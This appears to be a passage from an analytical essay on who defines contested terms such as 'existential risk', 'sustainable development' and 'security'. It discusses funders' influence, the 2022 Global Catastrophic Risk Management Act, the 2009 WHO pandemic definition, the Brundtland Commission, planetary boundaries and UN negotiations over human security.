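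Coefficient Giving now divides its work into funds. The list reproduced by the Longterm Wiki includes "Navigating Transformative AI" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities", with the description "Countering threats to civilization". The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, has moved away from the field's older language more openly. It has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017 and is now closing. *EA Funds Is Launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced a new fund whose work will largely overlap with it. Donors who once gave to protect the long-term future can now give to a fund named after a technology. The idea of humanity's potential may have first attracted some of them, but they evidently don't need it to keep giving.

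Other donors are also becoming more important. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its total for 2024, and Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year. As the number of large funders grows, any one of them will find it harder to impose a vocabulary on the field, though this helps less if they all share the same outlook.

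Money on this scale can change what experts work on, whatever definition the donors use. *Coefficient Giving*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports the complaint that the funder's biosecurity grants are "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and directing it towards an extremely unlikely kind of disaster. The complaint is plausible, since a virologist who spends a year on pathogens that could end civilisation can't spend that year on antibiotic resistance. Whether the shift is harmful depends on how likely and how bad the extreme cases are, and on how many other funders support work on the ordinary ones.

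The money has also reached government. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $2.87 million for a technology policy fellowship covering AI and biosecurity. Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, later reported that AI and biosecurity staff funded by Open Philanthropy were working in congressional offices, and quoted a critic who called the money for such posts "overwhelmingly lopsided". But access to politicians evidently doesn't guarantee that they adopt an adviser's priorities. One of Bliss's interviewees had heard lawmakers ask how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Senator Cory Booker told Politico he was concerned about "those existential things" but thought the AI already sorting people's job applications was more immediate.

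### Fear of losing funding

If Cremer's account is right, Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor has real counterparts. When she and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in 2021, she wrote that it was the 28th version and that some 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. She said some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication and told the pair privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors support much of the field. Other people privately thanked the pair for writing what they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

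The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and a leading longtermist, replied publicly that it pained him to hear what had happened. He said he would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or of the practical conclusions people draw from them. He invited suggestions and said he would consider them or pass them on to others by the end of January.

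Cremer's account is the most direct evidence that funders influence what the field's researchers are willing to say, but she described the reviewers' fears at second hand and wrote that she didn't know whether they were warranted. She did not report that any funder had refused a grant. And the reviewers were worried about offending powerful people, which is different from being unable to use another definition of existential risk.

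However, even unfounded fear can keep people quiet, just as Gary's politicians may have overestimated what US Steel would do. MacAskill's offer was generous and would help someone who already wanted to criticise the field under her own name. It would do less for a junior researcher who didn't want a prominent longtermist to know she disagreed with him.

### What Congress left out

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a better test of the definition's influence, because Congress had to write its own definition. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. The US Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains their original text and a version amended in committee. The U.S. Code contains the text that became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill.

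| | Bill as introduced | Bill as amended in committee | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | Same as the committee's version |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization" worldwide | Same | Same, without "destroy" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause extinction | Same | Threats that could destroy or disable critical infrastructure, or seriously harm civilisation |
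| Who leads the assessment | The president, with an interagency committee | Same | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |

All three versions define existential risk as human extinction. The law uses the word "potential" only to mean a possibility. Under the Act, neither a permanent world dictatorship that left people alive nor technological stagnation would be an existential risk.

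The final changes moved the law even further from the philosophers' concerns. Under a literal reading of the definition, a threat that only disabled critical infrastructure could count as a "global catastrophic and existential threat." The law also left the assessment to the departments that deal with hurricanes and terrorist attacks. The senators' committee explained only its own amendments, so the reasons for these later changes are unclear.

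Congress did adopt one of the field's ideas by treating very different dangers as a single category. The law's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. It requires expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, which means considering volcanoes and AI together. Fischhoff's work on hazards suggests that this grouping could matter more than the exact wording, because it can turn several neglected dangers into one that gets attention. But the field doesn't deserve all the credit for the grouping, since Bliss notes that the American legal scholars Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein wrote books about large-scale catastrophes without connecting them to research on existential risk.

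The law had little direct effect on funding. It required reports, plans and an exercise, and the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate their cost.

### Who advised on the Act?

*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill of the same name, cites two sources on the dangers. One is a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, and the other is a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government. The committee also says that agencies gave technical help in drafting the bill. It approved the bill by voice vote with ten senators present.

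Outside groups were involved too. *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*, a record published by ProPublica, shows that this group lobbied on both the Senate and House bills. One of its four lobbyists had worked at FEMA and on the staff of the Senate committee that handled the bill. In an effective altruism forum discussion of *New US Senate Bill on X-Risk Mitigation*, one commenter understood that the bill's drafters were "aware of the EA community" and could ask for help if they wanted it, and advised members of the movement not to organise a public campaign. Bliss says that the advocates he studied took a leading role in many recent legal and policy efforts on existential risk, but he kept most of the details confidential, so his study doesn't establish what they did for this bill.

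The sponsors gave more conventional reasons. In the press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman said COVID-19 had revealed deadly risks for which the country was unprepared, and Peters spoke about protecting people in Michigan. Neither mentioned trillions of future lives. People who had just lived through a pandemic could support such a bill without relying on Bostrom's definition.

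Advocates stayed involved after the bill passed. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, awarded $550,000 to Global Shield, an advocacy organisation it helped launch. In September 2024 Global Shield held a meeting where members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND discussed how to carry out the Act. If people from the field influenced the law, they did not get their usual definition into it. They may not have tried to include it, since "human extinction" is easier to explain to a senator than "the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

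### How RAND used the terms

RAND used the Act's definitions in its 2024 assessment and examined the six kinds of danger Congress had listed, with AI representing emerging technologies.

The effect of the definitions is clearest in RAND's treatment of climate change, which it did not identify as an existential risk. According to Pielke, the assessment found that any one effect of climate change could be devastating locally or regionally without becoming a global catastrophe. That finding addresses whether climate change could kill everyone or do severe harm worldwide. A potential-based definition would have required RAND to also ask, for example, whether extreme warming could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

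The choice of threshold may also have affected RAND's conclusion. RAND found no accepted standard for a catastrophic health risk from climate change, so it considered one from an earlier report, the death of a quarter of the population. Worldwide, that would be about 2 billion people, and RAND found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill so many, even over a century. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. If that rate continued for a century, the total would be 25 million. That exceeds the 10 million deaths that some researchers have proposed as the threshold for a global catastrophe, provided that deaths spread over a century count.

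Pielke welcomes the assessment because he thinks activists exaggerate the danger of climate change, and he contrasts their subjective values with RAND's scientific judgment. RAND's estimates may well be better than the activists', but choosing a threshold of a quarter of the population rather than 10 million people is a value judgment that can't be settled by climate modeling.

State legislators who have regulated AI have also preferred thresholds for casualties and damage. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill New York's legislature passed that year set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion.

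### The definition that triggered vaccine contracts

A dispute about the 2009 influenza pandemic shows more clearly how a definition can affect spending. Since 2003 a WHO web page had described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In May 2009, while a new H1N1 virus was spreading, the WHO removed those words after a CNN journalist asked about them. On 11 June it declared a pandemic by moving to phase 6, the highest level on its alert scale. The virus was milder than planners had feared, and several rich countries were left with millions of vaccine doses they didn't need.

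Critics such as the German doctor and politician Wolfgang Wodarg alleged that the WHO had changed its definition to benefit vaccine manufacturers. Their suspicion had some basis, because Britain and several other countries had signed contracts that took effect when the WHO declared phase 6, so the declaration could commit their taxpayers to buying vaccine.

Several inquiries followed. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO's lack of transparency and said that governments had wasted large sums of public money. An investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* the same month found that drug companies had paid experts who helped write earlier WHO guidance on pandemics.

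In 2011, a review committee convened by the WHO and chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found that the formal criteria for a pandemic depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how many people it killed. The web page had been inconsistent with those criteria. The committee found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the organisation for changing the page without explanation, which made an attempt to be consistent look like a secret change of policy, and for lacking an adequate measure of a pandemic's severity.

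The words the WHO deleted therefore had no financial consequences, but the formal criteria did, because governments had tied their contracts to them. Governments still had a choice. Poland faced the same declaration and bought no pandemic vaccine, and countries that did buy could have insisted on contracts that depended on the pandemic's severity or allowed them to cancel.

The epidemiology researcher Peter Doshi argued in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) that officials had prepared for a disaster while using a term that also covered much milder events. The term "existential risk" can cause similar confusion, as when journalists report Ord's estimate as the chance of extinction alone. But unlike the pandemic definition, Bostrom's has not been tied to anything like vaccine contracts, so nobody has to pay for anything when a researcher classifies a danger as existential.

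### Did the definition or the money come first?

Critics can point out that the definition and the funding spread together. Three explanations are plausible, and they have different practical implications.

The definition may have influenced funding because donors read Bostrom, accepted that losing humanity's potential would be an enormous loss, and gave accordingly. If so, a narrower definition might change what the field does. Or funders may have chosen a definition that suited them and supported the researchers who used it, in which case changing the definition would achieve little without more independent sources of funding. It may also be that donors and researchers already shared an outlook that led them to the same definition and the same causes. Spending might then barely change with a new definition, or with new funders who had the same outlook.

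The dates rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the funder invented the concept. Bostrom published his definition in 2002, long before Open Philanthropy existed. In notes from an interview with Carl Shulman, Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded who already worked on existential risk, beginning with Bostrom and his institute. In a later review of global catastrophic risks, it listed the few organisations already active and admitted that it did not have a strong understanding of how more money would reduce the danger. Open Philanthropy could still have helped the concept prevail over rival ones.

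The third explanation fits the rest of the record best. Cremer and Kemp observe that the writing of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoes the techno-utopian approach. Donors who share researchers' outlook don't need a definition to decide what to fund, which would explain why Open Philanthropy could use the label "global catastrophic risks" and still support much of the same work. But Bostrom's papers may have helped to create the values that donors and researchers now share.

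Funders could provide better evidence by letting independent researchers read their old grant files, including rejected applications. If Bostrom's definition affected funding, the files should include projects that staff supported because of the potential that could be lost, but would have rejected if they had considered only the risk of extinction. If funders favoured the definition, applicants who used a different one should have done worse with proposals of similar quality. Researchers might also have changed their vocabulary shortly before applying.

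The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 offers another test. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged much of his fortune, once valued at $29 billion, to reducing existential risk. After the collapse, many researchers had to look for money elsewhere. If they had used the language of potential mainly to please donors, those who turned to government agencies or ordinary scientific funders should have dropped it, while those who stayed with donors from the same movement should have kept it. Like Crenson's two steel towns, the two groups would have started in similar positions and then faced different pressures.

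An experiment would more directly separate the definition's effect from that of the values around it. Grant reviewers could score applications for the same project, some defining existential risk as extinction and others as the loss of humanity's potential. The projects should include studies of both pandemics and permanent dictatorship, because both definitions cover pandemics that could cause extinction but only the second covers dictatorship. If reviewers scored both versions about equally, the definition would have little effect on their funding decisions now, though it may have helped persuade them years earlier.

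## Who defined "sustainability", and by what authority?

Critics who want a mandate for the concept of existential risk can cite "sustainable development" as a precedent. It also concerns what people alive today owe to the future, and its best-known definition is also short and vague. But that definition came from a commission the United Nations had requested, and governments later endorsed the idea.

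### A mandate without a definition

In the 1983 resolution *Process of preparation of the Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000*, governments in the UN General Assembly asked for a special commission to propose long-term strategies for "achieving sustainable development", but they did not define the phrase. They adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country went on record against it. Conservationists had already been working on the idea, and the Environment & Society Portal traces some of the commission's thinking to a strategy that the International Union for Conservation of Nature published in 1980.

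The UN Secretary-General appointed Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, as chair of the World Commission on Environment and Development and Mansour Khalid of Sudan as vice-chair. Those two, rather than governments, chose the other members. The General Assembly wanted at least half the members to come from developing countries, and a majority did. Many were cabinet ministers, but Brundtland wrote in her foreword to the commission's report, *Our Common Future* (1987), that they had acted "as individuals" and not in their national roles.

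A farmer in Zimbabwe was therefore several steps removed from authorizing the commission's work. Her government joined a consensus at the UN, the Secretary-General then appointed a chair and vice-chair, and they picked the Zimbabwean minister Bernard Chidzero, who spoke only for himself. Soviet citizens had not even freely elected the government that joined the consensus. The Assembly did limit what the commission could do with this weak mandate by making clear in advance that its report would not bind governments.

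Public input was much more extensive. The commissioners held hearings on five continents and received more than 500 written submissions, totaling over 10,000 pages. The people they thanked included the president of Indonesia and a resident of a Brazilian shantytown. Eight governments, all from rich countries, provided the initial money, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations also made significant contributions. The commission thus still depended on wealthy donors despite its official mandate, though it had more of them than existential risk studies has had for most of its history.

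### The memo behind the definition

In *The Brundtland Commission*, the historian Iris Borowy (2013) uses the commission's archives to reconstruct how its members arrived at a definition. They began by agreeing that environmental protection and economic development supported each other. A public hearing in Oslo in June 1985 shook that agreement. After Scandinavian environmentalists described the damage done by industry, the Indonesian commissioner Emil Salim asked one of them how anyone could reconcile growth with the environment if growth and environmental decline had the same cause. The bewildered witness replied that the commission was supposed to answer that question.

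Commissioners from poor countries also objected to treating pollution as a problem everyone shared equally. Shridath Ramphal of Guyana, the Commonwealth secretary-general, pointed out that poor countries received hazardous waste from rich ones and that poverty forced their farmers to use land in ways that eroded it. By May 1986 North and South were heading for deadlock over an even more awkward question: would rich countries have to give up some of their wealth if better technology could relieve only some of the pressure on the environment?

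Nitin Desai, an Indian economist on the commission's staff, proposed a definition in a paper dated 27 June 1986. A development path is sustainable, he wrote, if it "meets needs of the present" and does not compromise "the ability to do the same in future". He added that rich people's consumption should stay within a range that everyone could eventually reach, and that growth had physical limits, even if nobody could say exactly where they lay.

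Members of the World Commission on Environment and Development accepted the paper as the core of their position but kept arguing about the details. The commission's staff prepared a *Revised draft of Chapter 2, 'Towards sustainable development'* (1986), now held in a Canadian archive, for a meeting in Moscow that December. The published version defines sustainable development as development that satisfies present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The commission gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor and warned that "interpretations will vary".

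The best-known definition of sustainable development therefore began with Desai, an unelected official, much as the definition of existential risk began with Bostrom, a philosopher. Jim MacNeill, whom an introduction to his *Brundtland Revisited* (2013) calls the lead author of the whole report, was also on the staff. But unlike Bostrom, who only had to satisfy an editor, Desai had to satisfy some twenty commissioners with opposing interests, any of whom could have refused to sign.

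The hearings influenced the commissioners by exposing a conflict they had overlooked, but the public did not write the definition or vote on it. Borowy thinks the definition's vagueness made wide endorsement possible but also made it easy to misread. To reach agreement, the commissioners wrote about "thresholds" instead of "limits to growth" and kept the points about wealth and lifestyles but made them less prominent. In its summary of Borowy's later book on the commission, Routledge describes the definition as "irresistibly simple" and says it diverted attention from demands for fundamental political and social change.

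### What governments changed

Governments treated the commission's report as advice. In December 1987 the General Assembly welcomed the report and invited governments to take account of it, but adopted a separate document, the *Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000 and Beyond*, which the United Nations presented as an "intergovernmental consensus".

Governments then qualified the definition. In May 1989 the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme, a body of government representatives, repeated the commission's wording but added that sustainable development implied no encroachment on national sovereignty and was not a new condition for receiving aid. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Council's views that December and asked that a series of regional conferences produce "a more concrete definition".

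Governments also bargained over what the concept would require of them. The UN General Assembly's *Development and International Economic Co-operation* (1989), a draft dated 14 December, called for "ensuring transfer" of clean technology to developing countries, including on non-commercial terms. The text governments adopted eight days later stressed only "the need to examine" how to provide it.

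Each side could still use the definition for its own purposes. In the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1989), Uganda's delegate closely echoed the commission's wording about present needs and future generations, then argued that poverty was the root cause of environmental damage in Africa. A Norwegian environmentalist could have quoted the same wording to argue against factories.

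The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 gave the idea its most prominent endorsement. According to a later United Nations report, governments adopted a declaration of 27 principles, an action plan called Agenda 21 and a statement on forests, and opened treaties on climate change and biological diversity for signature. The declaration was not legally binding. One of its principles came from a UN conference in Stockholm twenty years earlier, where states claimed a right to exploit their resources under their own environmental policies and accepted a duty not to damage other countries. At Rio, states changed "environmental" to "environmental and developmental". *Sustainable development*, an article hosted by Stanford University, comments that "nobody really knows what the sentence means", because developing countries read it as protecting their freedom of action and environmental groups read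 it as creating international duties.

In Agenda 21, governments at the United Nations also acknowledged that many earlier environmental treaties had been made without adequate participation by developing countries and might need revision.

The Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 were a more serious attempt to give the idea content. Governments negotiated 17 goals and 169 targets, and all 193 UN members adopted them. One target was to end extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, by 2030. This put a number on part of what "needs" meant. Governments had first done so in 2000, when they set a goal of halving the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day.

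### Can factories replace forests?

The Open University points out that people can disagree about at least three ideas in the commission's definition: development, needs and fairness between generations. Economists set about making the concept precise without waiting for governments to do it. They concentrated on what one generation must leave to the next, and divided into two camps.

Supporters of "weak" sustainability think a country must maintain the total value of its capital, which includes natural capital such as forests, fisheries and clean air, and manufactured capital such as roads, machines and buildings. On this view, more of one can make up for less of the other. Supporters of "strong" sustainability think a country must maintain its natural capital separately, or at least the parts of it that nothing else can replace.

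Suppose a country has natural capital worth 100 and manufactured capital worth 100. It cuts down forests worth 40 and uses the proceeds to build factories worth 50. Natural capital falls to 60, manufactured capital rises to 150, and the total rises from 200 to 210. The country has developed sustainably in the weak sense but not in the strong sense. It could have passed the strong test by cutting timber only as fast as the trees grew back.

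The result also depends on who sets the prices. If the forests had given a city flood protection worth another 20, the true loss of natural capital would be 60. The total would then be 190, and the country would fail even the weak test.

Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, defended the weak version by arguing that we owe future people a general capacity to live well, not any particular object. We don't know what they will want, and they may prefer a good hospital to a mine full of copper. Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics, answered that nature and machines usually work together, so a fishing boat is little use without fish. Copper has substitutes, so Solow's argument is stronger there, but Daly's is stronger for a stable climate.

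Both economists could say they were following the commission's definition, yet they would give opposite advice to a government that wanted to clear a forest. The World Bank uses weak sustainability in its official statistics. Since the 1990s it has published a measure of national saving that subtracts the depletion of natural resources and adds spending on education, so a country can make up for lost forests by building other kinds of wealth. No public assembly chose weak sustainability for this purpose. Finance ministers can read the figure without knowing that a rival school of economists would reject the substitution it assumes.

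### Who sets the planet's limits?

Natural scientists made sustainability precise in a different way. In 2009 Johan Rockström and more than 20 colleagues proposed the planetary boundaries framework. They identified nine processes that keep the Earth hospitable, including the climate, the ozone layer and the supply of fresh water, and proposed numerical limits for seven of them. They called the range within these limits a "safe operating space for humanity".

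"A Safe Operating Space for Humanity" (2009) set the limit for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million. It estimated that the danger lay somewhere between 350 and 550, and deliberately chose the cautious end of that range. The atmosphere already contained about 387. Someone who accepted all of the paper's science but was willing to run more risk could have chosen 450, which would have put the world inside the boundary instead of outside it.

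The scientists have revised the framework several times. In 2009 they judged that humanity had crossed three boundaries, and in 2015 they put the number at four. By 2023 researchers had set limits for all nine processes and found that humanity had exceeded six of them. In a 2025 update they reported that humanity had exceeded a seventh, the limit for ocean acidification.

The planetary boundaries framework soon drew the same objection that Cremer and Kemp later made to existential risk studies. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab*, Roger Pielke called the idea the basis for a "power grab by the experts". He drew on the social scientist Melissa Leach, who worried that scientific authority was closing down debates that people in different societies needed to have about their own futures. Utrecht University's *Critical review of the planetary-boundary approach*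 lists other critics, including development researchers, Earth scientists and people who want economies to stop growing.

Some of the framework's supporters had invited this reaction. In a 2011 article, Rockström and two co-authors described the boundaries as "non-negotiable" and imagined an institution above individual countries that would act as a "global referee". But they conceded in the same article that where to set each boundary was a normative judgment that depended largely on how people perceive risk, which is hard to reconcile with calling the boundaries non-negotiable.

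Pickering and Persson (2019) give the most developed reply to the critics in *Democratising planetary boundaries*. They accept that scientists can't set a boundary without value judgments. Even if everyone knew the exact temperature at which an ice sheet would collapse, someone would still have to decide how far below it to stay. But they think scientists may go beyond describing the options and call a danger unacceptable, provided they explain the standard they are using. They compare such a warning to a sign upstream of a hidden waterfall, since travellers remain free to ignore the sign.

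Their proposal separates "planetary boundaries", which scientists recommend, from "planetary targets", which governments negotiate. They borrow the distinction from agreements on air pollution. Suppose scientists estimate that a lake can absorb 10 units of acid a year before its fish start to die. Governments may settle on a limit of 15 because cleaner power stations are expensive. The scientists don't have to guess what politicians will accept, and anyone can see how far the political target falls short of the scientific advice.

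However, Pickering and Persson don't want scientists to set boundaries alone. They recommend that citizens and officials discuss the boundaries as well as the targets, and that scientists consider evidence about the public's attitude to risk when making their judgments. They also reject the argument that experts may set the limits as long as each society can choose how to stay within them, because a looser limit harms some regions more than others.

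This is a reasonable division of work, but it works only if the public can question the sign as well as ignore it. Very few people can produce a rival estimate of a planetary boundary. The framework makes criticism easier by stating its main assumption, that it is safest to stay within the conditions of the past 11,700 years or so, the only ones in which large-scale human societies are known to have developed. A critic who thinks modern technology lets people live safely outside those conditions can dispute that assumption directly.

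The scientists who proposed planetary boundaries could not make governments adopt the concept. It appeared in several drafts of UN decisions, but negotiators left it out of both the final statement of the 2012 Rio conference and the agreement that created the Sustainable Development Goals. One objection was that "boundaries" suggested restricting poor countries' growth.

### When does climate change become dangerous?

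Climate negotiators had already gone through a similar process with the word "dangerous". In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system, but they did not say how much warming was dangerous. The preparations had been fairly open by diplomatic standards. According to the United Nations University, the General Assembly had asked countries to involve scientists, industry, trade unions and campaign groups.

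The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, declined to define "dangerous" climate change for them. Pickering and Persson report that it concluded nobody can identify a single critical threshold "without value judgments" and assumptions about how to combine present and future costs. Scientists could estimate how many people a given rise in sea level would displace, but deciding how many displaced people would make the rise "dangerous" required a value judgment.

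European Union ministers adopted a 2°C limit on warming in 1996, and over the next decade it became the usual reference point in negotiations. The limit was too high for low-lying countries. The delegate of Trinidad and Tobago had already warned in the General Assembly's 1989 debate that rising seas threatened the territory of such countries. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, small island states and many of the poorest countries pressed for 1.5°C. Larger powers resisted, but the 2015 Paris Agreement committed governments to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

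The research followed the political decision. When governments adopted the lower figure, 1.5°C, they asked the IPCC to study it. In 2018 the panel reported that this much warming would destroy 70 to 90 percent of the world's remaining warm-water coral reefs, compared with more than 99 percent at 2°C. The lower figure has since gained legal weight. In 2025 the International Court of Justice described it as the primary temperature goal agreed by the parties to the Paris Agreement.

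The people most exposed to the danger thus helped to decide what counted as dangerous, although they had little economic or military power. The treaty's members usually decide by consensus, which gave small states influence that they would not have had in a scientific journal, but not control over whether the goal would be met. Average temperatures in 2024 were more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. One year doesn't breach a long-term goal, but governments' policies are not on course to meet it.

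### How far does the comparison go?

"Needs" in the definition of sustainable development plays much the same role as "potential" in the definition of existential risk. People can agree on either word while disagreeing about what it covers, and specialists then settle the disagreement in their models. Solow and Daly could both claim to be protecting future generations. Similarly, two researchers can both claim to be reducing existential risk even if only one of them regards a billion years without new technology as a disaster.

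The disagreements about existential risk go deeper in one respect, because researchers disagree about whether some futures are catastrophes at all. An island state and an oil exporter may disagree about how much to spend on preventing the sea from flooding the island, but neither thinks the flood would be good. It is easy to imagine a compromise between 1.5°C and 2°C, but hard to imagine one between counting the replacement of humanity by posthumans as a triumph and counting it as the end of everything worth protecting.

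The greatest political difference is that people who disliked a proposed meaning of "sustainable" had a forum where their objections could change it. Ramphal could delay a draft, governments could add a clause on sovereignty, and diplomats could strike out planetary boundaries. Bostrom's readers could publish criticism of his definition of existential risk, but no body existed where their refusal would have blocked it. The US Congress is the closest thing to such a body, and its own 2022 definition included human extinction but left out humanity's potential.

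A UN commission on existential risk would give objectors a similar forum, but it probably wouldn't settle what "potential" means. To win over rich, poor, secular and religious governments, its members might agree to protect "the ability of future generations to choose their own way of life". Governments would add that this implied no interference in their internal affairs. Researchers would still have to decide for themselves whether a society that had renounced new technology had that ability, but their answer would now carry the UN's name.

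The definition of sustainability gained wide agreement but lost precision. Defining existential risk as human extinction may avoid this problem, because "human extinction" is fairly precise and most people already think it would be bad. A commission could agree on that definition without ranking different kinds of society. It would still have to negotiate how much countries should pay to reduce the risk, and here the record of sustainable development is discouraging. Desai himself said in *Framing Sustainable Development*, twenty years after the report, that commitment to the idea had "not gone much beyond environmental authorities". Borowy describes a Norwegian-led study from the early 1990s which found that the commission's recommendations, even if fully carried out, were unlikely to both raise living standards and reduce environmental damage.

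She doubts that a blunter definition would have achieved more. In 2000 the People's Health Assembly, a gathering of health activists, called for rich countries to cut their consumption and pollution by 90 percent, and she thinks this had almost no effect. The vague definition is at least useful to campaigners, who can quote the Rio Declaration to any government that endorsed it and ask why its policies don't match. If they quote Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the government can reply that it never agreed to it.

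## Who defined "security", and by what authority?

Governments take security more seriously than sustainable development, where neglecting a promise risks embarrassment. They have built armies, kept secrets and imprisoned people for the sake of security, often without saying exactly what they were securing. If they came to treat existential risk as a security matter, its definition could affect people's lives far more directly than it does in a philosopher's article.

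### An ambiguous symbol

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the Yale political scientist Wolfers (1952) warned that "national security", by then one of the most persuasive phrases in American politics, might have no precise meaning. He feared that such phrases let everyone give a favourite policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". In the 1930s, Americans who appealed to the "national interest" mostly wanted leaders to put the country's economic welfare ahead of special interests. By 1952 they mostly meant protection from attack. Even supporters of the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route, stressed its military value, while some opponents said it would be vulnerable in a war.

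Wolfers started from a definition by the journalist Walter Lippmann, who called a nation secure to the extent that it can avoid war without sacrificing its "core values" and can defend them by winning a war if challenged. Anyone who applies this definition has to decide which values are core. Most countries include their independence and territory, but Britain once also included vaguely defined "regions of special interest". A country may acquire a military base to protect something it already has, then decide that the base needs protection too.

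A government must also decide how much security to seek and by what means. More security costs money that could pay for welfare, and rivals may feel threatened and build up their own forces, which can leave everyone no safer. After the First World War, France and President Woodrow Wilson could both call their approach to Germany a security policy, though France wanted to keep Germany weak and Wilson thought fair treatment would give it less reason to attack again.

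Wolfers wanted people who invoked the phrase to admit that they were making moral choices, though he didn't think the phrase was useless or that security was a bad goal. The same demand applies to researchers who invoke humanity's "potential". But Wolfers observed that the survival of major powers had seldom been at stake, which gave their citizens a reason to doubt leaders who asked for unlimited sacrifices. That reason is weaker when the danger is human extinction.

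### Secret definitions in the Cold War

Congress created the National Security Council and the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947 but did not define national security, leaving officials to work out what they were protecting. The diplomat George Kennan thought only a few centres of industrial and military power were vital: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland, Japan and the Soviet Union. He argued that the United States had to keep the Soviets from controlling the other three. In his view, a communist takeover in a poor country with little industry might be regrettable without endangering American security.

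In 1950 a small group led by Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as head of policy planning at the State Department, took a much broader view. Their report to President Harry Truman, NSC-68, held that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere", which meant that almost any country could matter. Truman hesitated over the likely cost, but he adopted the report's conclusions after North Korea invaded the South that June, and American military spending roughly tripled within a few years.

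Congress approved the money, and voters could punish Truman's party at the next election. But NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975, so the public could not examine its reasoning for a wider idea of security until then. Neither Nitze's group nor Bostrom had an electoral mandate. Bostrom published his definition and invited comments, while Nitze's group wrote theirs for a president who could act on it immediately.

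### How governments rewrote "human security"

After the Cold War, the UN Development Programme tried to redefine security. Its *Human Development Report 1994* (1994), written by a team under the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, associated security with people instead of territories and with development instead of arms. *Human Development and Human Security* (2021) lists the report's seven categories: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, communal and political security. According to the *Human Development Report 2014* (2014), the original definition covered constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression, as well as sudden disruptions to daily life. Haq's team wanted governments to pay for a global human security fund with the money they saved on weapons.

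Governments emphasised different parts of human security. Gasper (2020) traces its two main themes, "freedom from fear" and "freedom from want", to President Franklin Roosevelt's wartime speeches. Canada concentrated on freedom from fear, meaning violence, and helped lead the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Japan gave more weight to freedom from want and paid for a UN trust fund that supported development projects. The Commission on Human Security (2003), chaired by the former UN refugee chief Sadako Ogata and the economist Amartya Sen, tried to address both.

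Other governments worried that powerful countries would use human security as an excuse to invade weaker ones. Canada had also sponsored the commission that proposed the "responsibility to protect" in 2001. Under that principle, other countries may step in, with force as a last resort, when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities such as genocide.

At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders promised to discuss and define human security in the General Assembly, which took them seven years. The United Nations' *Follow-up to General Assembly resolution 64/291 on human security* (2012), a report by the Secretary-General, records that ten countries and two groups of countries sent written views, and that his adviser held five consultations in November 2011. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had recently fallen after a military intervention that the Security Council had authorised to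 protect civilians. This probably didn't reassure governments that feared interference. Some governments thought a legal definition would be counterproductive, so the Secretary-General proposed a "common understanding" instead.

The Secretary-General's draft already made large concessions. It ruled out the use of force, promised full respect for sovereignty and created no new legal obligations. Governments went further in the final negotiations. He had written that human security "aims at ensuring" the survival, livelihood and dignity of all individuals. The UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012) instead called it "an approach to assist Member States" in dealing with challenges to their people's survival, livelihood and dignity. Governments ruled out "coercive measures" as well as force. They also kept a sentence saying that human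 security does not replace state security, but dropped the next one, which said that each depends on the other. UN News (2012) reported that they adopted the text by consensus.

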